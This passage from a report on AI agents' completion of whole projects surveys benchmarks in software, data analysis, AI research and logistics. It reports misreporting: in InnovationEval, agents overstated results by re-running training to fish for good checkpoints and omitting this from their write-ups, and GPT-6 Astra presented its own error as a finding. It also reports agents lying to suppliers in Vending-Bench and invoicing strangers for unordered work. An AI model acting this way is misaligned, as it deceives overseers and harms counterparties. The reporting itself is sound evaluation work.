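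- Build and configuration, 51.85%. The agent repairs a project that no longer compiles, for instance because two components need different versions of the same library, or sets up a new build process.
- Monitoring, 20.56%. The agent watches a running program with command-line tools and has to detect faults such as a memory leak or a disk that is filling up.
- Issue resolving, 23.87%. The agent fixes a reported bug.
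- Test generation, 13.87%. The agent writes a test that shows whether a bug fix works.

Monitoring differs from most programming because the evidence changes over time. A single reading of memory use can look normal even when there is a leak, so the agent has to compare several readings. Tang and colleagues found that agents planned these sequences of readings badly and misused the tools. The researchers suspect the models had seen few examples of this work in training.

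Agents scored surprisingly low on bug fixing and test writing, given how well they did on similar Python benchmarks. Tang and colleagues think leaked solutions may have inflated the Python scores and that compiled languages are harder for the models. Both explanations are plausible, but the low scores are nearly a year old, and agents' scores on other programming benchmarks have risen a great deal since. The monitoring result is also imprecise because it comes from 34 tasks, and experts planted the fault in 29 of them.

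None of the four parts includes releasing the package an agent builds, which would involve deciding when to give it to customers, getting permission, watching how real traffic affects it and withdrawing it if something goes wrong. Tang and colleagues mention AIOpsLab and IT-bench, two other benchmarks that cover faults in running systems, but these test diagnosis and repair in simulated or limited settings. A realistic test of release would put real users at risk, which may be why researchers have avoided it.

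### Software stages and their measurements

The next table lists the best reported result for each stage. These results come from different models and tasks, so multiplying them would not give the chance of completing a whole project.

| Stage | Benchmark | Best reported result | Date | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering requirements | *SWE-CoWork* | 64% of the requirements that colleagues held | November 2026 | Partial credit |
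| Design | Not measured separately | – | – | – |
| Building from a specification | SWE-AGI | 19 of 22 programs | February 2026 | Full completion |
| From scattered requirements to tested code | *SWE-CoWork* | 8 of 101 assignments | November 2026 | Full completion |
| Changes across repositories | CrossSWE | 58.5% of cases | November 2026 | Full completion |
| Writing tests | DevOps-Gym | 13.9% of tasks | January 2026 | Full completion |
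| Build and configuration | DevOps-Gym | 51.9% of tasks | January 2026 | Full completion |
| Release to live users | Not measured | – | – | – |
| Monitoring | DevOps-Gym | 20.6% of tasks | January 2026 | Full completion |
| Maintenance, long chains of requests | *Multi-step SWE* | 18.5% of attempts | November 2026 | Full completion |
| Maintenance, project milestones | SWE-Milestone | 38.0% overall score | Early 2026 | Partial credit |
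| Maintenance, project milestones | SWE-Milestone | 13.4% of milestones | Early 2026 | Full completion |
| Maintenance, months of project history | SWE-CI | Under half of tasks for most models | March 2026 | Full completion |

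## How much of a data analysis or research project do agents complete?

Agents can carry out many clearly specified analyses, but they are much worse at deciding what to analyse and interpreting the results. In November 2026, none of six AI models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task from Epoch AI's own work. The best model averaged 82% against that standard.

Mistakes in an analysis can also be harder to notice than mistakes in software. If a booking system gives two people the same slot, customers will soon notice, but an average calculated from the wrong rows looks just like a correct one.

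### Choosing the question

Practitioners rate understanding the problem as the most important stage, but it is hard to test. Some of the best evidence comes from science. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models generated research ideas from recent papers, and the scientists who wrote those papers rated the ideas. Replies came from 6,749 scientists. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect doesn't exist, while human scientists did so more freely. Data analysts must constantly consider that possibility, because a price cut or an advertising campaign may have made no difference.

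The ratings are an imperfect measure of how good the ideas were, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own. They also don't measure whether an agent could work with a client to clarify a vague question. Automated graders agreed only weakly with the scientists, so an automatic test of this stage would be unreliable for now.

### Finding and cleaning the data

In a large firm, the table an analysis needs may be one of thousands, some of them outdated copies. KramaBench reproduces part of this problem with collections of raw files from six fields, including astronomy, law and archaeology. It has 104 tasks, according to *Fail Loudly* (2026), and originally tested whether a system could get from the raw files to an answer. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) adapts it to test only whether a system finds the right tables. The astronomy collection alone has about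 1,500 tables.

On small, clean databases the same system was nearly perfect, with an average F1 score of 95.8%. F1 combines precision P, the share of chosen tables that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant tables that the system chose:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The paper rightly concludes that small databases don't test the hard part of the search. The measure is also lenient if the goal is a finished analysis. If a question requires three tables and the agent picks two of them and no others, precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%, but the agent may be unable to answer the question.

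DA-Code's 500 tasks include data wrangling, which means cleaning messy data and getting it into a usable form. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey, lists other benchmarks in which agents find and repair faulty data. Such tests need a known right answer, but in a firm, only someone in the sales department may know whether a sale recorded at £0 is a typing error or a free sample.

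### From a data file to a chart

*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 275 data-science tasks. The agent works on an ordinary Linux desktop, where it sees screenshots and operates programs such as a code editor, a browser and a notebook for running analyses.

In one task, the agent gets two files of data on mobile phones. It has to write a program that calculates a new figure for each phone:

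efficiency ratio = battery power × talk time / weight

A phone with a battery power of 1,000, a talk time of 12 and a weight of 150 would have a ratio of 80. The agent then groups the phones by whether they take two SIM cards and whether they support 4G, draws a bar chart of each group's mean ratio, and names the group with the highest mean. A program checks the output, and the agent succeeds only if everything is right.

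The instructions specify nearly every choice an analyst would otherwise make, including the formula, the groups, the type of chart and the format of the answer. The formula is a poor measure of efficiency. If two phones have the same weight and talk time, the one with the larger battery gets the higher "efficiency" ratio, although it uses more power to do the same job. A good analyst would question the formula before drawing the chart, but the checker gives full marks to an agent that follows the instructions.

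As of August 2026, the best agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7% of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better. The open-weight models all scored below 1%, probably mainly because they failed at operating the desktop. Rahman and colleagues list this among the common failures, along with coordinating tools and reasoning over several steps. Scores this low don't seem to reflect skill at analysis. In *DABstep* (2025), where agents could answer questions about financial data by writing code, the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 got 11.0% of the hard questions right in early 2025, and the best model got 14.6%.

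Rahman and colleagues describe the tasks as covering the full data-science lifecycle, and sort them into six categories:

- Data acquisition, such as loading files from several sources.
- Exploratory analysis, such as looking for outliers and correlations. This is the largest category, with 43.3% of the tasks.
- Feature engineering, which turns raw columns into more useful ones, like the efficiency ratio.
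- Modelling, which means training and comparing predictive models.
- Evaluation and deployment, such as testing whether a difference is statistically significant.
- Visualisation and reporting, including charts, written reports and slides.

"Full lifecycle" overstates what the tasks cover, because the fifth category includes validation, tuning and significance tests but not deployment. A separate 43.3% figure is the share of tasks that involve only one stage. Many of the datasets are popular and public, so contamination is possible.

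### Tests of separate stages

*DAComp* (2025) tests work on data pipelines, the programs that collect and reshape data for analysts, separately from the analysis itself. Agents plan a pipeline in one group of tasks, build one in another, and in a third change one safely when requirements change. In a fourth group, they answer open-ended questions using prepared data. As of December 2025, a single test that carried one agent's work through all four was still a future goal, so agents never had to analyse data that their own pipelines had corrupted.

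*AgenticDataBench* (2026) scores the result of the finished task, then uses a language model to compare the agent's solution with a reference solution and identify the skills that the agent applied wrongly. This is an easy way to locate failures in a long analysis. However, the language model may mistake a different method for an error, even when it leads to a sound answer.

Tests of charts have a similar problem. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026) grades scientific images and graphics with AI judges and fixed rules. Before grading, it can redraw an agent's image from a standard camera angle on a standard background. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the agent's own choice of angle and background, which often determines whether a reader can see the pattern.

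The last stage is upkeep. *ArrivalBench* (2026) reports that pipelines written by agents are correct at first but go wrong over time. Late data could cause this. For example, a pipeline's total for Monday's sales could be correct on Monday night but wrong by Wednesday, when a shop sends in its missing receipts. A test that runs the pipeline once on fixed files can't detect this.

| Stage | Available test | What the test leaves out |
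|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Scientists' ratings in Evans | Working out with a client what to ask |
| Finding the data | KramaBench | Getting permission to use the data |
| Cleaning | DA-Code | Asking colleagues what odd entries mean |
| Modelling | *DSAgentBench* | Deciding whether a model is needed |
| Checking | *DSAgentBench* | Noticing that the experiment itself is faulty |
| Interpreting | *DAComp* | Working from data the agent prepared itself |
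| Reporting | *SciVisAgentBench* | Whether readers make better decisions |
| Deployment | None of these benchmarks | Putting the result to use in a firm |
| Upkeep | *ArrivalBench* | Changes in what the firm needs to know |

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to test agents on complete pieces of work under real job conditions. In February, its researcher Anson Ho gave agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. In the larger October 2026 version, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

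In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded agents' work with rubrics based on what it expects of employees, so a score of 100% would mean that the agent could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The agents did best at coding and data analysis, where the task was well defined. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a graph too crowded to read easily, even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a clean, simple one.

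In November, Hong tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, evidently a lower standard, when analysing a data center.

On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so a firm couldn't solve these problems by having the agent review its own work.

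These results come from a small number of tasks at one organisation, whose staff set the standard for their own jobs. "Rejected or revised" is also a strict definition of failure, since managers often send back an employee's first draft.

### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the work

A rubric score counts the criteria an agent met, but a criterion can take anywhere from a minute to a week to satisfy. Hong and colleagues warn that the agents may have met mostly the easier ones. A person also has to check every criterion to find out which ones the agent missed.

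Suppose that a report would take an analyst 10 hours without an agent. The agent's draft meets 13 of 20 criteria, or 65%, and the analyst needs two hours to check it. The time the agent saves depends on what is wrong with the other seven:

| What is wrong | Checking | Repairs | Total | Hours replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, separate faults | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours | 70% |
| The hardest parts of the report | 2 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 20% |
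| An early error that spoils everything after it | 2 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours | −20% |

These numbers are invented, but all three cases could receive the same rubric score. In the last case, the analyst would have done better to start from scratch.

Likewise, the rise from 65% to 82% could save Epoch AI a great deal of time if the agents now get the difficult parts right, but very little if they mainly make fewer small mistakes. A record of the hours staff spent fixing the agents' work could show how much time was saved, which the average score doesn't measure.

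### How a wrong setting became a finding

In one of the October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) each model could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

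An error like this can badly distort a result. If a model would have answered 80% of the questions correctly, but 22% of its runs ended early at random, its measured score would be 0.78 × 80%, or about 62%. In practice, the runs that ended early probably wouldn't be random, because harder questions usually take more text to work through. The models would then seem to fail at hard problems when they had only reached the limit on text length.

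The conclusion can still be wrong even if the agent does every later step competently. The agent can add up the results correctly, draw a clear chart and write a readable summary, and it may earn rubric credit for each. Fixing the mistake takes seconds before the experiment starts, but afterwards someone has to repeat the runs and rewrite the analysis.

A careful researcher would probably have caught the error by opening a few of the empty answers. The agent had the same evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, so a check that only confirmed the 22% figure would not have revealed it.

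### A task that Epoch AI has partly automated

Epoch AI removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. This is good evidence of real automation, because the organisation that set the standard also changed its own work practices.

A basic chart is easy to hand over because the data and the purpose are already settled, a person can see most faults at a glance, and replacing a bad one takes little effort. The same model produced the crowded graph, but that task also involved choosing what to leave out.

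Removing the task also changes what the test measures. If Epoch AI drops tasks once agents can do them, only tasks that agents fail will remain. "No model met the standard on any task" could then stay true while agents took over more of the organisation's work. To track the share of work that agents can do, Epoch AI would have to keep counting the tasks they can do and weight each task by the hours staff spend on it.

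### A whole research project

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests a longer project, from the first idea to the written result. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a better method of post-training, which is further training that improves an existing language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. The evaluators compared the results with SDPO, a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

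On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing baseline. It made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the evaluators compared the two methods after similar training times. The gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. If a useless method's scores vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the baseline. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. A reader who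 relied on either report would have thought the project had succeeded.

The target may be too hard for 15% to serve as a grade, since most human researchers wouldn't match a published advance on demand either. The test also has no human group for comparison and is based on a single invention. But the agents had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its results, and so did Fable 5 when the evaluators gave it the paper's text. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments.

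More time can help, at least when the agent gets reliable feedback. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, 39 of them in science and machine learning, on which agents work for at least 12 hours. They can submit versions of their work to a separate judge, which runs hidden checks and returns scores or comments. Averaged over many tasks, the best score so far, S, closely followed this curve over time t:

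S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. With invented values of 60 points for S_max, two hours for t_mid and 1 for β, an agent would score about 51 points after 12 hours and only about 55 after 24, and no amount of time would bring its score to 100.

*EdgeBench* measures improvement, so it can't show how many projects an agent would finish. It also keeps the agent's best score even if the agent later makes its work worse, whereas a client receives the last version. Few analysts have an automatic judge like the benchmark's, because a firm that could already check the answer to its question automatically would often not need the analysis.

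In the largest experiment with whole studies, which ran for twelve weeks in 2026, 936 agents from 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, with code and data, and reviewed one another's work (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit the papers. Under these rules, the agents were responsible for every stage after the choice of topic. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the results as rigorous but less original than human research, and reports that the agents still needed human guidance.

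The agents were more honest about their mistakes than those in InnovationEval. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. It may have helped that other agents could read and question each study, and that a shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Maier also notes that most of the studies were experiments on fairly small language models, and that anyone could check them by running the code.

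Most business analyses have no such ledger, and firms could benefit from adding one. It would catch invented figures and copying errors, but not a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's with the token budget, where the figure was correct and 22% of the runs did end without an answer.

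## What has been measured in logistics and supply chains?

Researchers have tested agents in logistics mostly by having them order stock in simulations. Agents have also run a few small real shops, and the freight company C.H. Robinson publishes counts of the tasks its agents carry out. None of this evidence shows what share of real shipments agents handled from order to delivery without human help.

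In the simulations, agents usually make money and sometimes beat people. Their results against simple ordering software are mixed.

### Twenty vending machines for 180 days

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, had a single agent manage 20 simulated vending machines at factories, campuses, housing estates, shops and offices. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan, empty machines and a catalogue of 1,372 drinks and snacks. Each simulated day has four steps:

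1. Orders from about three days earlier arrive in a shared warehouse, and the simulator charges rent.
2. The agent gets a summary of its cash, stock and sales, and can look up details such as the weather forecast.
3. The agent orders products, sets prices and sends staff to fill machines. Visiting a machine costs 35 yuan for the day, however much the staff put in.
4. The simulator works out what customers want and how much of it they can buy.

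Shi and colleagues based demand on six months of sales from 99 real machines. Customers buy more when a machine is full and prices are low, and demand changes with the weather and holidays. If customers want twelve cans and the machine has only eight, it sells eight and the agent never learns that they wanted four more. An agent that keeps its machines half empty can therefore mistake its own shortages for low demand.

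The score is the agent's net assets on the last day:

net assets = cash + Σ (unit cost × unexpired units in stock)

Buying 100 cans at 2 yuan each leaves the score unchanged, because 200 yuan of cash becomes 200 yuan of stock. Selling them at 3 yuan each adds 100 yuan, minus rent and the cost of visits. Expired stock adds nothing to the score.

The simulator reproduced the total volume of later sales from 67 machines to within 0.7%. The effect of prices is less certain because Shi and colleagues chose the settings for it themselves and did not test them against real sales.

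### Agents and ordering software

Firms used software to order stock long before language models existed. A common rule sets a target and orders whatever is missing:

order = target − stock on hand − stock on the way

The target depends on the ratio p / (p + h), where p is the profit on one sale and h is the cost of keeping one unsold unit for one period. If p is 4 and h is 1, the ratio is 80%, and the firm should hold enough stock to meet demand 80% of the time.

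Shi and colleagues compared five agents with a program that uses a rule of this kind and adjusts prices by trial and error:

| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Average shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 89% |
| Ordering program | 211 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42% |

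All the agents made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, in all three of its runs. Full machines helped GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek's agent also had full machines, but it spent too much on storage and visits to beat the program. In one run, it sent staff back to a campus machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit. The second visit cost 35 yuan and added four items.

Kimi K3 repeatedly ordered the same bundle of 21 products. It bought 80 more units of one product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held more than 2,100. The standard rule subtracts existing stock, which would have prevented this purchase.

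These results come from one simulated world and don't include flagship models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The ordering program combines textbook methods, so GPT-6.1 Sol might not beat a large vending company's software.

Agents outperformed a formula on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The formula alone scored 0.445, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494, and the model scored 0.538 when it could see the formula's recommendation and override it. Delivery delays make a perfect score of 1 impossible, and *SabreAgent* (2026) gives the feasible maximum as 0.866.

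The language model detected sudden changes in demand and orders that never arrived, and it accounted for the seasonal demand for swimwear. The formula was better at the arithmetic of long delivery times, and it didn't treat random variation as a trend. Combining them therefore makes sense, but a firm that does so can't attribute the whole result to the language model.

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play three of the problems in a classroom:

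| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Model, with a person's guidance every few periods | 0.464 |
| Person, after seeing the model's recommendation | 0.534 |

The model alone did slightly better than people using the formula. But in the best arrangement, a person decided on every order, so the model handled none on its own. Occasional guidance produced no measurable improvement.

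### The beer game

Business schools have used the beer game since the 1960s to teach how supply chains go wrong. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. The team tries to minimise the total cost of unsold stock and late orders.

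Players often forget about beer already on its way. Suppose a wholesaler wants 100 crates, has 20 in stock and expects another 60. It should order 20. If it forgets the 60, it orders 80, and the distributor sees a jump in demand that no customer caused. The distributor may then order even more from the factory. This growth in the swings in orders along the chain is called the bullwhip effect.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language model in each of the four roles. With the small model Qwen-3 4B, costs were 77% lower than for student teams, and up to 80% lower with spending limits and shared information. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers did about as well as students, which supports using students as the comparison. The results don't show that agents beat ordering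 software, which automatically subtracts stock already on its way.

The agents were also inconsistent. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, the team using GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927 and a highest cost of 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, small differences between runs grew over the weeks and along the supply chain. Sampling each decision up to 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the model's ordering strategy was poor and its mistakes were not just random. A spending limit reduced GPT-5 mini's average cost by 25%.

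It is less clear whether reminding agents about stock on its way would help. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), a study of a similar chain with one product and one port, proposes testing this. Long and colleagues found that such information helped little and often made the swings worse.

### Suppliers that cheat, and agents that lie

Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, adds negotiation. The agent gets $500 and one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, emails them to negotiate prices, stocks the machine and answers customers who want refunds. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year.

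In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents often got worse as a run went on, although each step was simple. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the best agents now stay consistent all year. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that estimate, which is not based on results from people playing the game.

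A high balance can also come from conduct that would harm a real firm later. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier, which matched the false price, that it paid $1.00. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Real suppliers might stop dealing with such a customer, but the savings still count toward the score.

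Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the best result on the Remote Labor Index, came only 12th in a test where AI models ran a simulated vending machine for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that it recognised the test and suspected that supplier failures and complaints were traps. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. It might have traded more boldly with a real machine, so its rank may understate its ability.

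### Small shops with real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reports that in the first phase, Claude quickly found suppliers of unusual products but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a drink that cost $15 online. Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler, and its staff stocked the shelves.

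The second phase used newer models and better tools, such as a stock list with the purchase price of each item. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it replied to a customer. But it could not pay, so a person had to approve every purchase. Staff also had to intervene in bad deals, including a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which is illegal in the United States.

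The agent was easier to exploit outside the company. An agent with $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and Futurism reports that these decisions ruined it financially. Andon Labs had seven real machines by August 2025, and its staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

Two trials in 2026 removed most of the human help. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. Two of them invoiced strangers a total of $12,431. An agent built on Qwen 3.8 billed nearly all of this, for code audits the recipients hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

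Newer models also failed to make a profit in a trial that Andon Labs ran from 30 November. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a loss of about $2,700. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, but it sold nothing. The trial lasted about three days, which is a very short time for a new business to become profitable.

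These trials provide more evidence about customers than about logistics. The office shops had real stock, but the agents only had to keep a fridge or a few machines filled, and people moved the goods. The businesses that Bottleneck Labs describes sold online services, such as rewriting CVs, so they had no stock to order. None of the agents had to book a lorry, allocate warehouse space or find another carrier when one cancelled.

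### What a freight broker counts

C.H. Robinson is an American freight broker, which arranges for carriers to move other companies' goods. It says it has hundreds of AI agents working autonomously on pricing, planning, orders, appointments, capacity, routing, tracking, documents and invoicing. The list covers most stages of a shipment, but it doesn't show how often agents complete any of them.

The company's figures measure several different things:

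| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 3 million tasks | Separate steps, such as a quote or an order | All the tasks that shipments required |
| Over 1 million quotes | Prices sent to customers | How many led to a shipment |
| 1 million orders | Orders that AI processed | Total orders, and how many a person corrected |
| Appointments at 43,000 locations | Places where AI books appointments | The share of bookings at each place |
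| 600 hours saved a day | Estimated staff time on orders | Total hours spent on orders |

The first figure comes from C.H. Robinson, the figures for quotes and orders come from Transport Topics' *C.H. Robinson Expands AI Agents Across Shipment Life Cycle*, and the last two come from an interview with the chief executive in McKinsey's *The Exchange*. None of them includes the number of cases that agents passed to people.

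The missing totals could be large. C.H. Robinson says it manages 37 million shipments. If each needed one task at each of the nine stages above, there would be 333 million tasks, and 3 million would be less than 1% of them. This isn't an estimate of the real share, because the two figures may cover different periods and the task count has grown. Slides presented in May by C.H. Robinson (2026) give the count only as "millions".

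The 600 hours are more informative, because they equal a working day for 75 people. The figure would be even more useful alongside the total hours and the time staff spend checking the agent's work.

C.H. Robinson also compared truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026, and found that those with AI-handled orders and appointments reached the market 11% faster on average. The agents may have caused this by answering sooner, or they may have received simpler shipments that would have moved faster anyway.

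### Agents, older software and robots

C.H. Robinson had used other kinds of AI for more than a decade before it launched its first generative agent in 2023, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson delivers on AI, but investors still skeptical*. The chief executive's reported productivity gain of over 40% is measured from the end of 2022, before that launch. The gain can't be credited to language-model agents alone, because older software and changes in how staff work could account for part of it.

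The quotes and orders are easier to attribute to generative agents, because the company says that agents handle them. Even so, an agent may only replace the person who typed in the request, by reading a customer's email and passing the details to an older program that still sets the price.

Warehouse robots are also a separate technology from AI agents. A robot can carry shelves to a packing station using conventional control software, without any language model. A company that reports the share of orders "handled by AI" could be counting robots, route-planning software and agents together.

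### Stages without a completion rate

Most tests cover one part of the chain at a time, as *SupChain-Bench* (2026) also points out. Set against the stages of a logistics project, the evidence looks like this:

| Stage | Closest evidence | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and ordering stock | AutoVend, InventoryBench, the beer game | Results in real firms |
| Finding suppliers | Vending-Bench 2, Project Vend | Large contracts and long relationships |
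| Quotes, orders and appointments | C.H. Robinson's counts | The share completed without a person |
| Choosing carriers and routes | C.H. Robinson's list of stages | How often the agent's choice works |
| Picking, packing and moving goods | Project Vend, where people did this | Any work by the agent |
| Exceptions | Late deliveries and failed suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 | How real exceptions end |
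| Returns | Refund requests in Vending-Bench 2 | Getting the goods back |

In AutoVend, the agent decides which machines staff should visit, but each visit costs the same wherever the machine is, so AutoVend does not test route planning.

The lack of data on exceptions matters most for claims about labour. Suppose a broker handles 1,000 shipments, of which 950 are routine and take a person five minutes each, while 50 go wrong and take two hours each. An agent that handles every routine shipment and passes on the rest completes 95% of the shipments but replaces only 44% of the hours. Agents may also be able to handle some of the difficult cases. C.H. Robinson (2026) has agents that track down missed pickups and work out how to keep the freight moving.

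## Can success on single tasks be extrapolated to whole projects?

A firm that knows how often an agent succeeds at each kind of task could estimate how many whole projects it would complete by multiplying the success rates of the stages. It could also compare the project with the agent's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes half the time. Both methods rely on assumptions that often don't hold for real projects, and for a long project their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred.

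### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a project has n stages and fails if any one of them fails. Let p₁ be the chance that the agent gets the first stage right, p₂ the chance that it gets the second right once the first is right, and so on. The chance of completing the project is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the stages are independent, meaning that an agent's chance of success at each one doesn't depend on what happened before, a firm can multiply the success rates from separate tests to estimate the share of projects the agent will complete. An agent that gets each of six stages right 90% of the time then completes 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the projects. To complete half of them, it needs a success rate of 0.5^(1/6), or 89%, at every stage.

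| Success per stage | Six stages | Twenty stages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 1% |
| 90% | 53% | 12% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% |

Small gains in the success rate at each stage can produce large gains in the share of projects finished. If each project in the Remote Labor Index had six equal, independent stages, the jump in finished projects from 21.3% to 41.3% in late 2026 would only require success per stage to rise from 77% to 86%.

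### Linked stages

An agent tested on a single stage normally starts from correct inputs. In a project, it starts from its own earlier work, which may contain unnoticed faults. Suppose these faults lower the success rate by five percentage points at each stage, from 90% at the first to 65% at the sixth. The agent would then complete only 21% of six-stage projects.

Earlier work can also cause problems later even when it is correct. OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, points out that early implementation choices constrain later work. For example, a booking system that stores times without a time zone could pass every test until the client opens an office abroad.

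But multiplication can also give too low a figure, because some projects are easier than others. Suppose half the projects are easy and half are hard, and an agent gets 99% of stages right in the easy ones and 81% in the hard ones. Its average is 90%, but it completes 61% of the projects rather than the 53% that multiplication predicts. The gap can be much larger in real results. The best agent on *Multi-step SWE* passed 56.8% of steps. If steps were independent, it would solve at most 6% of chains of five or more steps, but it solved 18.5%.

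Multiplying success rates measured inside whole projects also counts earlier errors twice, because those rates already include the errors' effect on later stages. Suppose an agent gets a stage right 90% of the time when every earlier stage is right, and 50% of the time after an error. It completes 53% of six-stage projects. The 50% rate doesn't change that figure, because a project with an error has already failed. But it does lower the agent's average success rate, from 90% at the first stage to 74% at the sixth, and multiplying the six averages gives only 28%.

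### Checking and repair

The formula so far assumes that a failed stage stays failed. If the agent notices a failure with probability c and then repairs it with probability r, its success rate at that stage becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × r

If p is 90%, an agent that notices 80% of its failures and repairs half of those reaches 94% per stage and completes 69% of six-stage projects. If it notices only 20%, it completes 57%, barely more than without any checking. The ten agents in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* correctly judged whether code worked only 53% of the time, which suggests that many agents may be closer to the 20% case when they have no outside test.

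*LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 20 long programming tasks, selected from more than 1,000 candidates. As of February 2026, every agent, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, passed fewer than 20% of the tasks. Agents did better when they could correct themselves in response to error messages. They improved more when a person gave them a plan or helped along the way, but both count as interventions.

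Most of the failures in *LongCLI-Bench* came early in the task. If agents succeeded at the same rate at every stage of a six-stage project, their first failures would be spread fairly evenly, with 21% at the first stage and 13% at the last. Errors that build up over a long task therefore can't fully explain the failures, and many of these agents seem to have started badly.

### Everyday projects with linked subtasks

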